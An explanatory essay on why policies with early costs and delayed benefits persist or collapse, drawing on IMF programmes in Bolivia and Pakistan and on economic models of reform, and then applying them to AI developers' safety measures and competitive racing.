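# Binding commitments or public persuasion: how policies with near-term costs are made to last

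## Where the question comes from and what it means to own a policy

Many policies impose early losses on the people who carry them out, while the benefits come later or go mainly to others. A government that cuts spending loses support before its finances recover, and a company that adopts an expensive safeguard pays for it at once while its competitors may not. Researchers who study economic reform have long asked what keeps such policies in place, and there are two competing answers. One is that a policy lasts when open discussion has persuaded those who must carry it out and those who could stop it. The other is that persuasion wears off once the losses begin, and only rules that penalize abandoning the policy will keep it in place. A policy's adopter is the government, firm or group that must carry it out and bear its cost. A near-term cost is a loss that the adopter suffers soon after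 adopting the policy, before any benefit arrives.

Bolivia offers a recent example from government. In September 2026 its Congress approved a $1.9 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot meet their payments abroad. DT Next's *Bolivia approves USD1.9 billion IMF deal, eliminates diesel subsidies* reports that within hours President Rodrigo Paz ended the state subsidy on diesel, a step towards meeting the lender's demands. Mondaq's *Bolivia Braces For Renewed Unrest As IMF Loan Arrangement Advances* reports that pump prices rose 83 per cent after the decree and that Paz put the cost of the old subsidy at $55 million a week. The benefits he promised, an end to diesel shortages and more money for schools, hospitals and roads, take time and are spread across the whole population, while truckers and farmers pay more from the first day and the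 government risks unrest.

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, faces a similar choice when a model is ready to sell but its safety tests are not finished. If the company delays the release, it gives up months of revenue and perhaps loses some customers to a rival that doesn't wait. The delay lowers the chance of an accident, but most of that benefit goes to other people, and nobody can later identify an accident that the delay prevented.

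Economists studied this question as "policy ownership" while debating why governments so often abandoned the reforms they had promised the IMF.

### How an IMF programme works, and why programmes went off track

A government that wants an IMF loan sets out the policies it intends to follow, usually in a letter of intent. The IMF's executive board then approves an arrangement, which assures the country that it can borrow up to a set amount over a set period. The IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality* (2002) provide for payment in instalments, for targets that the government has to meet before it can receive them, and for reviews by the board, normally every six months. Conditionality means making a benefit, such as a loan instalment, depend on stated policy actions. Under the guidelines, an arrangement is not an international agreement, so a government that misses a target breaks no treaty.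 It loses access to the next payment unless the board grants a waiver because the lapse was minor or temporary or the government has corrected it.

Bolivia's loan runs for three years. IMF staff and the government reached agreement on 29 July 2026, Congress voted in September, and by 12 October the IMF had paid the first $214 million, according to 24EcoNews' *IMF Unlocks $214 Million as Bolivia Braces for Fuel Subsidy Cuts* (2026), a short news digest. Ghana is much further along. After the fifth review, it had received about $2.8 billion of the $3 billion it secured in May 2023, according to MyJoyOnline.

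A programme is complete when the country becomes eligible for the last instalment. Drazen and Isard (2004) explain in *Can Public Discussion Enhance Program Ownership?* that a country can qualify by complying with the conditions, obtaining waivers or agreeing modified conditions, so completion doesn't require meeting all the original conditions. Even so, about three in ten of the programmes approved between 1973 and 1997 missed the completion date originally agreed.

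Some of these failures had causes outside anyone's control, such as a fall in export prices. Johnson's *Country Ownership of Reform Programs and the Implications for Conditionality* attributes the rest to poor design or poor implementation, and traces poor implementation to a lack of political will or administrative capacity. Many analysts came to see one cause behind both poor design and poor implementation: governments short of money had accepted programmes that lenders had largely written, and then had little attachment to them. Critics of the IMF added that it negotiated almost entirely with a few senior officials.

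The lenders had their own reasons for taking up the idea of ownership. *Fostering ownership* (Best 2014) traces it from the World Bank, whose evaluators reported falling success rates in the early 1990s, to the IMF, where staff began to discuss it in the mid-1990s. Harsh criticism of the IMF's conduct in the Asian financial crisis then gave its managers a motive to cut back conditions and talk of ownership instead. Best notes with some scepticism that by attributing failure to a lack of political commitment, staff at both institutions could place some responsibility on the borrowers without fully admitting their own. If that is right, a usable definition of ownership has to let somebody judge it before a programme fails, because otherwise the lender can always claim afterwards that the borrower was not committed.

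### The IMF's definition and the charge of circularity

The staff statement attached to the IMF's 2002 guidelines defines national ownership as "a willing assumption of responsibility for a program of policies" by the officials who formulate and carry out those policies. They take on this responsibility because they understand the programme to be achievable and in the country's best interest. In *Principles Underlying the Guidelines on Conditionality* (2006), staff changed the definition to "a commitment to a program of policies" and added that measures are more likely to be "implemented and sustained" with such commitment. The 2002 guidelines were still current when staff presented the *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025), which covers 132 programmes and may reaffirm or revise the guidelines.

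Drazen and Isard call the IMF's definition circular because it implicitly relies on the picture of a programme that reaches its completion date. The wording itself does not seem circular, since an official can willingly take responsibility for a programme that later collapses. The definition becomes circular when somebody tries to apply it. Nobody can observe willingness directly, and the IMF concedes that judgements about ownership are "inherently subjective and difficult", so observers are tempted to infer ownership from the outcome, which it then cannot explain. Johnson and Wasty had described this problem in a 1993 study of World Bank loans, which Johnson quotes. Observers conclude that the country owned the programme if it succeeds, and that it did not if the programme falters.

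Johnson and Wasty's own remedy was to score ownership on things an observer can look up. They asked who had taken the initiative in drawing up the programme, and how far the main policymakers agreed on the causes of the problem and the solution. They also asked what the top leaders had said and done at the outset, and what the government had done to win support outside its ranks.

Johnson instead says that a country owns a programme when it accepts, without coercion, full responsibility for the outcome, including the consequences of failure. This definition has the advantage of separating ownership from success, since a country can own a programme that fails. But it is less useful to a lender or regulator who wants to know whether a policy will still be in force in three years.

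### Ownership as a probability

Drazen and Isard define ownership in two ways. Broadly, it is the extent to which a country is oriented towards meeting a programme's conditions regardless of any incentives from lenders. For practical use, they define the degree of ownership as the probability that a country will adopt a programme and complete it without significantly weakening the reform effort. Under the second definition, ownership is a matter of degree, an analyst can estimate it in advance, and a government that completes a programme by weakening it does not count as fully owning it.

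The second definition equates ownership with the probability of completion. This makes the claim that owned programmes are completed more often true by definition, so no record of past programmes could confirm or refute it. The two definitions also differ where persuasion and rules compete. Suppose a government dislikes a programme and carries it out to the end only because it needs each instalment. Its probability of completion is high, so it owns the programme on the second definition but not on the first. The two definitions fit together only if the probability is the one that would hold without the lender's money. Ownership in this combined sense is an adopter's willingness, technical capacity and political ability to carry a policy through without outside incentives.

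Those three parts come from Drazen and Isard, and they do the most to keep the idea of ownership from being circular, because an observer can look for each of them before the outcome is known. Willingness is the obvious one. Technical capacity matters because a finance ministry may sincerely intend to raise revenue but have no administration able to collect it, and it makes little sense to say that a country owns a programme it has no hope of carrying out. Drazen and Isard give the most weight to political ability. A government may want to cut a deficit and know how to do it, but still face a blocking group, an organised interest inside or outside the government that can stop or undermine the policy.

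The parts overlap. A tax office that never audits the president's friends may lack skill or permission, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### Whose ownership counts

The IMF's definition raises a puzzle that Konstantinidis and Reinsberg (2019), in *IMF Conditionality and Ownership*, trace to an earlier paper by Drazen. If a government already believes a programme is in its country's interest, why should the lender make the money depend on it?

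Drazen, in *Conditionality and Ownership in IMF Lending*, answers that a country does not have a single interest. A reformist government may own the programme while the country does not, because domestic groups oppose reform. Conditions then make sense even though the government agrees with them. Boughton and Mourmouras (2002), in *Is Policy Ownership An Operational Concept?*, add that conditions are usually a compromise between what the IMF and the authorities first wanted. The authorities sometimes come to regard the compromise as their own, but sometimes they sign it only for the financing and carry it out poorly.

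Bolivia in 2026 shows how far a government's support for a policy can differ from the country's. Paz's government negotiated an IMF loan for months, and Congress approved it with the votes of the centrist and right-wing parties that dominate both chambers. Yet road blockades had paralysed much of the country in June and July, and the main labour federation opposed the agreement. Business leaders who had largely supported Paz's reforms were also uneasy. According to TimesLIVE's *Resistance to Bolivian IMF deal grows as groups meet over fuel crisis* (2026), the government had not disclosed the terms by early September, and a civic leader in Santa Cruz demanded to see the letter of intent. A minister had called a diesel pricing measure an IMF "condition" and then retracted the remark. By late November, a second instalment of $212 million was expected and transport operators had called an indefinite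 strike, according to 24EcoNews' *IMF validates Bolivia's economic turnaround as transport strike threatens collapse* (2026).

The case counts somewhat against Johnson's suggestion that citizens should show their acceptance of a programme through a referendum or their representatives, perhaps in parliament. Bolivia's representatives accepted by a comfortable margin, but the vote did not bind people who could close roads. Political ability has to include the groups that can block a policy outside the legislature.

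Konstantinidis and Reinsberg (2024) have since tried to measure government ownership in *Government Ownership of IMF Conditionality Programs*. They start from a comparison with what the government would have done without the IMF. In their model, a government chooses reforms to maximise its political support, *g*, a weighted average of general welfare and contributions from special interests. A loan condition requires the government to carry reform in some area to at least a level *x̄*. They measure ownership by the shadow price of that requirement, α = d*g*/d*x̄*, the change in political support when the required level rises by one small step. A government that would have gone that far anyway loses no support. If the condition requires more reform than the government would have chosen, α is negative, and the model predicts less real reform the larger the loss. Because *g* includes contributions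 from special interests, the measure mixes willingness with political ability, which may be unavoidable since the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

Drazen and Isard distinguish two tasks for a government that wants to reform. The first is to show ownership that already exists, which matters most for countries that have broken earlier promises and now have to convince others that something has changed. The IMF is only part of the audience. Bolivia's economy minister, for example, told senators that the agreement would reassure other lenders and help to secure about $5 billion more. The second task is to build ownership where it is weak, by winning support for reform in general and for the particular measures in the programme. A government may need to do both at once, but they require different methods. For example, evidence that the president is sincere does little to win over a truckers'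 union that already believes this and objects to the price of diesel.

### A programme that anyone would own

Suppose a programme requires a government only to publish its budget on time and hold two seminars on taxation. Every government would be willing to do this, nearly all would be able to, and no interest group would bother to object. The probability of completion would be close to one, so ownership would be almost complete by Drazen and Isard's definition, even though the programme would be almost worthless.

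They see the problem and compare such a programme to a diet that overweight people will happily follow because it barely changes what they eat. They conclude that ownership for its own sake is not a sensible aim. Their definition does not exclude such a programme, though. It requires that nobody significantly weaken the reform, which rules out a strong programme that a government later dilutes, but not one that was weak from the start. Ownership should therefore be assessed only together with how much the policy changes and what it costs the adopter. This also makes it harder to show that discussion works merely by weakening the policy, since talks that end in a milder policy will usually produce more agreement.

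At the opposite extreme, Drazen and Isard doubt that the IMF will often deal with a country that has complete ownership from the start, since a country with the will, skill and political strength to reform would not need the IMF. That seems too strong, because a country can be fully determined to reform and still run out of dollars. But most countries in an IMF programme probably do lack some part of ownership.

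### What Drazen and Isard claimed in 2004

Drazen and Isard use "public discussion" to mean the ways in which policymakers exchange information with the public, both while drawing up a programme and when explaining it. They defend it against economists who think that it only produces weaker programmes. But they call it "wishful thinking" to suppose that discussion alone can bring complete ownership of a programme with significant short-run costs. The groups that would bear those costs still have an incentive to undermine the programme, however well they understand the reasons for it, so its funding needs to depend on meeting conditions. For reforms that impose no costs on powerful groups, such as clearer property rights, better accounting standards and stronger tax collection, discussion alone may achieve nearly complete ownership.

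The first half is a claim about incentives. A union leader may accept every figure in the finance ministry's presentation and still prefer that somebody else's members take the cut. More information does not remove that preference, and may strengthen it by showing the members exactly what they stand to lose.

The second half is shakier, because the supply of costless reforms may be small. Stronger tax collection costs tax evaders, who are often powerful. Clearer property rights cost those who profit from the confusion. Drazen and Isard partly allow for this by limiting the claim to settings of "good government", where there is little inherent incentive to oppose such reforms, but that condition assumes away much of the difficulty. They also say that they break no new theoretical ground and argue mainly by example. Their paper gives a reason to expect the pattern but does not test it systematically.

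Johnson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about conditions. He argues that if a country freely adopts sound policies and can be expected to carry them out in full, the lender does not need to tie its money to particular policy steps. It should pick borrowers who own their programmes and let them carry those programmes out. Yet he makes this depend on explicit and enforced rules that limit how long a country may go on borrowing and punish late repayment. Like Drazen and Isard, he does not rely on conviction alone, but he disagrees with them about whether the rules should apply to the policies or to the loan, and about how well a lender can recognise ownership in advance.

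### Two games

Drazen and Isard use two small games to illustrate the limit of discussion. The players are two organised interests, Blue and Green, and a government can adopt a programme only if both consent. They choose their actions at the same time. They may talk beforehand, but this is what economists call cheap talk, which binds nobody and does not change the payoffs. In each cell below, Blue's payoff comes first.

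The first is a coordination game, in which each side wants to match the other's choice and neither gains by breaking an agreement to do so.

| | Green plays Left | Green plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue plays Up** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Blue plays Down** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both sides choose at random, they match half the time and each can expect ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If Blue instead announces that it will play Down and Green believes it, Green does best with Right, which gives it 3 rather than the 1 it would get from Left. If Green plays Right, Blue does best to play Down as announced. Blue has no reason to lie, since it gains nothing from a mismatch. The announcement alone raises each side's payoff from 2 to 3. Two ministries are in roughly this position if they both want a common accounting standard and do not much mind which one it is.

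The second game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Up and Left represent cooperation, such as accepting a share of the cuts. Down and Right represent defection, such as protecting one's own subsidy and leaving the cuts to others.

| | Green plays Left | Green plays Right |
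|---|---|---|
| **Blue plays Up** | 7, 7 | 4, 8 |
| **Blue plays Down** | 8, 4 | 5, 5 |

If Green cooperates, Blue gets 7 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. If Green defects, Blue gets 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Defecting earns Blue one more point in either case, and the same is true for Green. Both therefore defect and receive 5, although each would have received 7 if both had cooperated.

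Talk does not help here. Blue may promise to play Up, but Green still does better with Right even if it believes the promise, and Blue still does better by breaking it. Green also can't infer Blue's intentions from the promise, because Blue wants Green to cooperate either way and would make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it. The players in the table care only about the numbers in it, but Drazen and Isard caution that people in experiments often cooperate in such situations, especially when they play repeatedly, and that communication may help them.

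A government or a lender can also change the payoffs. Suppose the IMF makes a loan only if both groups accept the programme, and the loan is worth two points to each. Each group now gets 9 if both cooperate and still gets 8 if it defects alone, so neither gains by backing out. Joint defection also remains stable, because a group that switches to cooperation alone falls from 5 to 4. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, and talk is useful again because each group now needs only to be confident that the other will accept. Drazen and Isard have this kind of change in mind when they describe governments that "sweeten the deal" for interest groups.

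In real policies too, the sweetener has to be large enough, and its size can be calculated. When Paz ended the diesel subsidy, he announced about $79 million in cash for 2.9 million Bolivians, along with cheap loans for truckers and small producers. The cash comes to roughly $27 per person, and its total equals about ten days of the old subsidy, based on Paz's weekly cost figure.

### Durability and binding commitments

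A policy can last until the completion date in a loan agreement and be abandoned a week later. For policies with near-term costs, what matters is durability, which means that the policy stays in force, and people keep complying with it, after it first imposes a serious cost. We can't yet tell whether a subsidy cut announced for next year, or a safety rule that has never delayed a product, is durable.

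In April 2026, during a $7 billion IMF programme, Pakistan's government raised petrol prices steeply to pass on the increase in world oil prices. About 24 hours later, the prime minister undid the rise by cutting the petrol levy by 80 rupees a litre, according to Dawn's *IMF and subsidy* (2026). The government had adopted the policy and clearly had the technical capacity to change a price, but it abandoned the policy in the face of public anger.

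A commitment is binding if breaking or revising it brings a penalty that the adopter cannot waive alone. An IMF loan is binding in this sense, although it is not a treaty, because only the IMF's board can release the next instalment or excuse a missed target. A company policy is not binding, however strict its wording, if the company can rewrite it without penalty.

Persuasion and binding overlap more than the definitions suggest. Drazen and Isard point out that a government that takes a public position changes its own payoffs, because it will look foolish or dishonest if it retreats. It cannot waive that embarrassment by itself, so a public promise binds it a little and to that extent is no longer cheap talk. How much the promise binds depends on how many people would notice a retreat and mind.

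A formal condition can also be weaker than it looks. Pakistan's reversal happened under a programme that had conditions, and Dawn's editorial writers did not expect it to end the current agreement with the IMF immediately. The government then introduced a new fuel subsidy in September. By November the IMF was insisting that Pakistan phase it out, and a payment of about $1 billion still needed the board's approval, according to Arab News' *IMF reiterates Pakistan should phase out fuel subsidy*.

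## Four kinds of near-term cost and the resistance each produces

Pakistan's government abandoned its petrol price rise within about a day, but we can't tell from the size of the rise what would have saved it. Adopters back out of costly policies for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against the others. Some cannot hold out until the benefit arrives. Sometimes everybody agrees that someone must pay, but each group waits for another to do it. People may also oppose a policy because they can't tell whether they will gain or lose from it, and a company may accept a cost only if its competitors do too.

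Reforms often fail. Albrizio, Balima and colleagues (2024), writing for the IMF, tracked reform attempts in 76 countries between 1996 and 2023. Nearly 20 per cent of the attempts to open electricity markets to competition, and almost half of the attempts to keep older people in work, were never carried out. Governments passed others only after weakening them. Early costs and late gains can't fully explain these failures, because many successful reforms have them too.

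### Costs that the adopter will recover

A near-term cost is recoverable when the adopter that bears it also receives the later benefit. If the benefit is larger than the cost, one would expect the adopter to go through with the policy. When it doesn't, the usual explanation is impatience.

Impatience makes people break their own plans only when they give extra weight to the present. Suppose managers decide in January on a safeguard that will cost 10 in June and save 15 in December. If they give half weight to everything that isn't immediate, the cost counts as 5 and the saving as 7.5, so they approve it. In June the cost counts in full, as 10, while the saving still counts as 7.5, so they cancel, even though they have learned nothing new. Managers who discounted the future at a steady rate would either reject the safeguard in January or go through with it in June.

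*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a plan can also fail when nobody is impatient. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere, and the policy would cost nothing. But people can see that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. This problem is called time inconsistency, because the plan that is best today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

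Kydland and Prescott set this out in a model with two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, people respond with decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on the policy they expect later. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would choose it so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0,

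where X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which people respond. The last term, beginning with ∂X₁/∂π₂, is the effect of the later policy on what people do earlier. In the flood plain, it represents the houses that nobody builds because they expect no levees. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already settled and that term drops out of the calculation. The government then solves a different equation and usually chooses a different policy.

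The same reasoning applies to inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that can choose freely each year is therefore tempted to create a little more inflation than people expect. People anticipate this, so the government ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment. Kydland and Prescott emphasise that the failure is "not due to myopia", since the government takes the whole future into account every time it decides. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result is surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households, where there are no losers to compensate or opponents to persuade.

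More explanation does little against time inconsistency, because the people who build on the flood plain are the ones who understand perfectly that the government would later give in. The government's later choice has to change. A law against building there works because it prevents the government from facing that choice.

A developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model could fail in much the same way. Suppose the developer promises not to release models above some capability level until certain safeguards are ready. If investors and customers expect it to relent, they finance data centres and sign contracts on that assumption. By the time the model exists, those contracts have made holding it back far more expensive than it was when the developer made the promise. This could happen even if the developer meant it.

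Still, time inconsistency doesn't defeat every policy. Once an invention exists, it would be efficient to cancel the patent and let everyone use it, but Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose this. The debate is instead about how long patents should last, because cancelling them would obviously discourage future inventors. Governments seem able to keep a rule when the damage from breaking it is this easy to see.

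### Costs that each group hopes to shift

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1989) study why governments delay a reform that everyone knows is unavoidable. They consider a country with a large budget deficit, where taxes will have to rise eventually and waiting only makes the problem worse. The reform is delayed because groups disagree about who should pay the new taxes. This is a disputed cost, because somebody must bear it and each group hopes it will be somebody else.

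They describe the result as a war of attrition, a term from biology for a contest in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up. In their model, the first of two groups to concede pays more than half of the new taxes, and the other pays the rest. Until one concedes, the government covers part of its deficit in wasteful ways, such as printing money, and both groups suffer from the inflation. Each group knows how badly it suffers but can only guess how badly the other does.

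A group holds out as long as waiting is worth the cost. It concedes at the point where

cost of waiting a moment longer = chance that the other side concedes in that moment × gain if it does.

Suppose the new taxes total 100 and α is 0.7, so the group that concedes pays 70 and the other pays 30. Winning therefore saves a group 40. If each further month of inflation costs a group 4, it should wait another month as long as it thinks the other side is more than 10 per cent likely to concede in that month. At first the chance may seem higher than that, since the other side may be suffering badly. It falls with each month that passes without a concession, until one group decides that waiting is no longer worthwhile.

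A more uneven split leads to a longer delay. If α were 0.9, winning would be worth 80, and a 5 per cent chance of winning would be enough to justify waiting another month. With an even split, neither group would gain anything by waiting.

Alesina and Drazen find this pattern in several historical cases. After the First World War, parties in France, Germany and Italy agreed that deficits had to fall. The right wanted proportional income taxes and taxes on goods, while the left wanted levies on capital and more progressive income taxes. France stabilised its finances in 1926 under Poincaré, with a programme quite similar to one he had proposed in 1924. Israel's successful programme of July 1985 also contained many measures that the government had previously rejected. In France and Italy, stabilisation came when the right consolidated its power, and the burden fell disproportionately on the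 working class. The losing side seems to have lost the power to resist rather than been persuaded.

Alesina and Drazen chose these cases to motivate their model, so the cases can't also test it. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) later used the model to guide a study of a large sample of countries. It found that governments were more likely to stabilise during a crisis, soon after taking office, when they had a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. The findings about majorities and constraints fit the model well, because a strong government can impose a division of the cost instead of waiting for a concession. The finding about crises is weaker support, because almost any theory would predict that a government that can no longer borrow will cut its deficit.

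Everyone in this model already agrees that reform is necessary, so a campaign to explain the deficit would change nothing. Better information about how long each group could hold out might end the contest early, but the groups' own claims are unreliable because a group that is close to giving in has an incentive to say it can last for years. A group accepts the cost only when the split becomes fairer, delay becomes more painful, or the group loses its power to block reform.

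### Costs whose bearers nobody can yet identify

A reform can also fail because people don't know whether they will gain or lose from it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that voters may reject a reform that most of them would support once it was in place.

Take a country of 100 voters and a reform that would give 51 of them 5 each and cost the other 49 one each. The country would gain 255 and lose 49, and everyone knows this. But only 49 of the winners know who they are. The other 51 voters include 2 winners and 49 losers, and none of them can tell which they will be. Each of them therefore expects

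(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −0.76.

All 51 vote no, and the reform fails 51 to 49. If the government had introduced it anyway, 51 people would have been better off and could have voted to keep it.

The result doesn't depend on such extreme numbers. In Fernandez and Rodrik's own example, 60 per cent of people work in an industry that will shrink. A third of them would gain 0.2 by moving to the growing industry, and the rest would lose 0.2. Each can expect to lose 0.067 on average, so the majority votes no without being confused or afraid of risk. Yet 60 per cent of the whole population would have gained, counting those already in the growing industry.

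Uncertainty can also lead people to vote for a reform that hurts most of them. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 90 per cent of people start in the shrinking industry and each expects a small gain of 0.015. They vote for the reform, but 70 per cent of the population loses, and the next vote can repeal it. Voters therefore learn who loses from a bad reform once it passes, but they don't learn who would have gained from a good reform they rejected, so they go on rejecting it. This gives existing policies an advantage. It also means that early support for a policy can be a poor guide to its durability, if the support comes from people who don't yet know that they will lose.

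Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of businesses, which later became the reforms' strongest defenders. Because these are the leading cases of reforms that lasted, they don't show how often imposed reforms remained unpopular.

Explanation can help more here, because voters who learn that they will gain have a reason to change their votes. But often nobody knows in advance who will gain. In Fernandez and Rodrik's formal model, a worker finds out how much it costs to change industries only after paying for the preparation. A finance ministry could therefore publish everything it knew and still be unable to tell a particular worker whether to vote yes.

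Compensation could be a better answer, but only if the winners can't cancel it after the reform. In the example with 100 voters, the winners could pay each loser 2, at a total cost of 98. Each winner would keep about 3.1 and each loser would end up 1 ahead, so everyone should vote yes. But after the reform the 51 winners know who they are, and they can use their majority to stop the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that such transfer schemes may be time-inconsistent for this reason. Unless the payments are protected from such a vote, the voters who are unsure should still vote no.

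The outlook is somewhat better in *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a reply in the *American Economic Review* to their paper of the same title. It argues that a reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it. Those who move then vote to keep the reform, even if they would have rejected it when they were certain of its effects. A reform can therefore build its own support, but only if it stays in force long enough for people to move.

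### Costs that depend on what rivals do

A competitive cost is one whose size depends on whether the adopter's rivals pay it too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives a simple example, in which two teams share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that takes safety precautions pays for them and also moves more slowly. Suppose the market is worth 12 in each round and a careless team moves twice as fast as a careful one. Two careless teams get 6 each, and so do two careful teams, before the cost of the precautions. But if only one team is careful, it gets 4 and its rival gets 8, so a team that becomes careful alone loses a third of its share. If the direct cost and the risk of disaster are small enough, this is the prisoner's dilemma again.

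*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and being first matters a great deal. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

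Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than letting an equally careful rival win by *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

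*s* = μ / (*en*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Safety falls as enmity increases and as more teams join. If teams know their own capability, or everyone's, the formulas are longer. The table below applies them with μ = 2.

| Probability of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
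| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Rivalry has the expected effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they were surprised to find that teams that know more take greater risks. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning, so it gives up little by cutting safety. If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so with *e* = 1 a leader that is ahead by 0.3 runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. However, if capability matters little and enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information, though complete ignorance is still safest. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent when both know everyone's capability and 56 per cent when each knows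 only its own.

This doesn't show that AI developers should keep their capabilities secret, because the teams choose their safety levels only once and can't respond to what the others do. Real companies release a series of models and can change their pace as they watch their competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that when two firms choose how fast to advance, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A likely reason for the difference is that firms can keep to an agreement only if they can see when somebody breaks it. Information about who is ahead can therefore increase the temptation to race but also make an agreement not to race easier to police.

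People in one experiment responded to a race roughly as the model of public information would suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The researchers varied the players' private risk and asked whether players reacted mainly to that risk, to their own attitude to risk, or to their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. The game was idealised, and its players, unlike companies, had no boards, lawyers or customers.

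Some researchers doubt that the payoffs take this form. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that, on the usual view, racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that this view overestimates the benefits of winning and neglects the dangers of racing, including the greater chance that opponents will race too. If that is right, a developer that races is mistaken about its own interests, and a good argument might change its behaviour. That seems more plausible for the danger of a worldwide disaster, which the developer would also suffer, than for a six-month delay that loses its customers to a competitor.

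Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering *e* by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses their model to study a promise by AI firms to share extraordinary profits. Such a promise should make losing the race less costly, but only if the losers expect the winner to keep it. Without such a change, a developer facing a competitive cost needs to know that its rivals will bear it too.

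### Where AI safety measures fall

Few AI safety measures impose only one kind of cost. A misuse classifier, for example, screens users' requests or a model's answers and blocks dangerous content. It uses computing power on every exchange it checks, and it sometimes blocks harmless requests. These errors may be rare on average but still affect a few customers heavily. A biology laboratory that asks about viruses every day will have harmless requests blocked far more often than an accountant will, and it may switch to a competing provider that doesn't screen.

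Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives some evidence on these costs in a post on the third version of its safety framework, its published policy on which safeguards apply at which levels of capability. In May 2025 it activated a set of safeguards that included classifiers it had built to block content that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It says it did this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gives no figure for these costs, and it is judging its own policy. But the safeguards were still in use nine months later, so a company in a competitive market could evidently bear the cost.

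Protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, is partly in the developer's own interest. A stolen model is a lost asset, so much of the cost is recoverable. At the highest level of protection, though, the main obstacle is a lack of what Drazen and Isard call technical capacity, rather than any of the four kinds of cost, and neither persuasion nor a penalty would supply it. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, quoted by Anthropic, a standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

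Outside testing takes staff time and may delay a release, but a bad result would hurt the developer more. Because no company knows before the tests whether its own model will fail, developers might agree to a common testing rule and then turn against it once the results show who has lost, as the voters do in Fernandez and Rodrik's second example. Publishing the results also shows competitors how capable the model is, which under the race model could increase the pressure to cut back on safety. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, although its models at the time did not yet trigger that requirement.

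The cost of delaying a release is mainly competitive, because rivals that don't wait can take the developer's customers. The developer would recover part of that cost if the delay prevented an accident that would have damaged the company itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the incentive to race into similar parts: how heavily a developer discounts the future, how much of the hazard it leaves to others, and how much it gains from winning.

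Training pauses, which OpenAI tried in 2026, add a dispute over who should bear the cost. The leading developer would like a joint pause that preserves its lead, while the second-place developer would rather catch up first. Developers may all agree that the industry should slow down, yet each may wait for the others to act, as the parties did in France in the 1920s.

| Measure | Main kind of cost | What would have to change for a reluctant developer |
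|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Competitive, partly recoverable | Classifiers become cheaper and more accurate, or rivals use them too |
| Protection of weights | Recoverable, up to the limit of the developer's capacity | Managers give later losses more weight; at the highest level, the state helps |
| Outside testing | Bearers unknown until the results arrive | Companies that fail cannot withdraw from the rule |
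| Delayed release | Competitive | Rivals delay as well |
| Training pause | Competitive and disputed | Developers agree on a division of the cost and can check that others keep to it |

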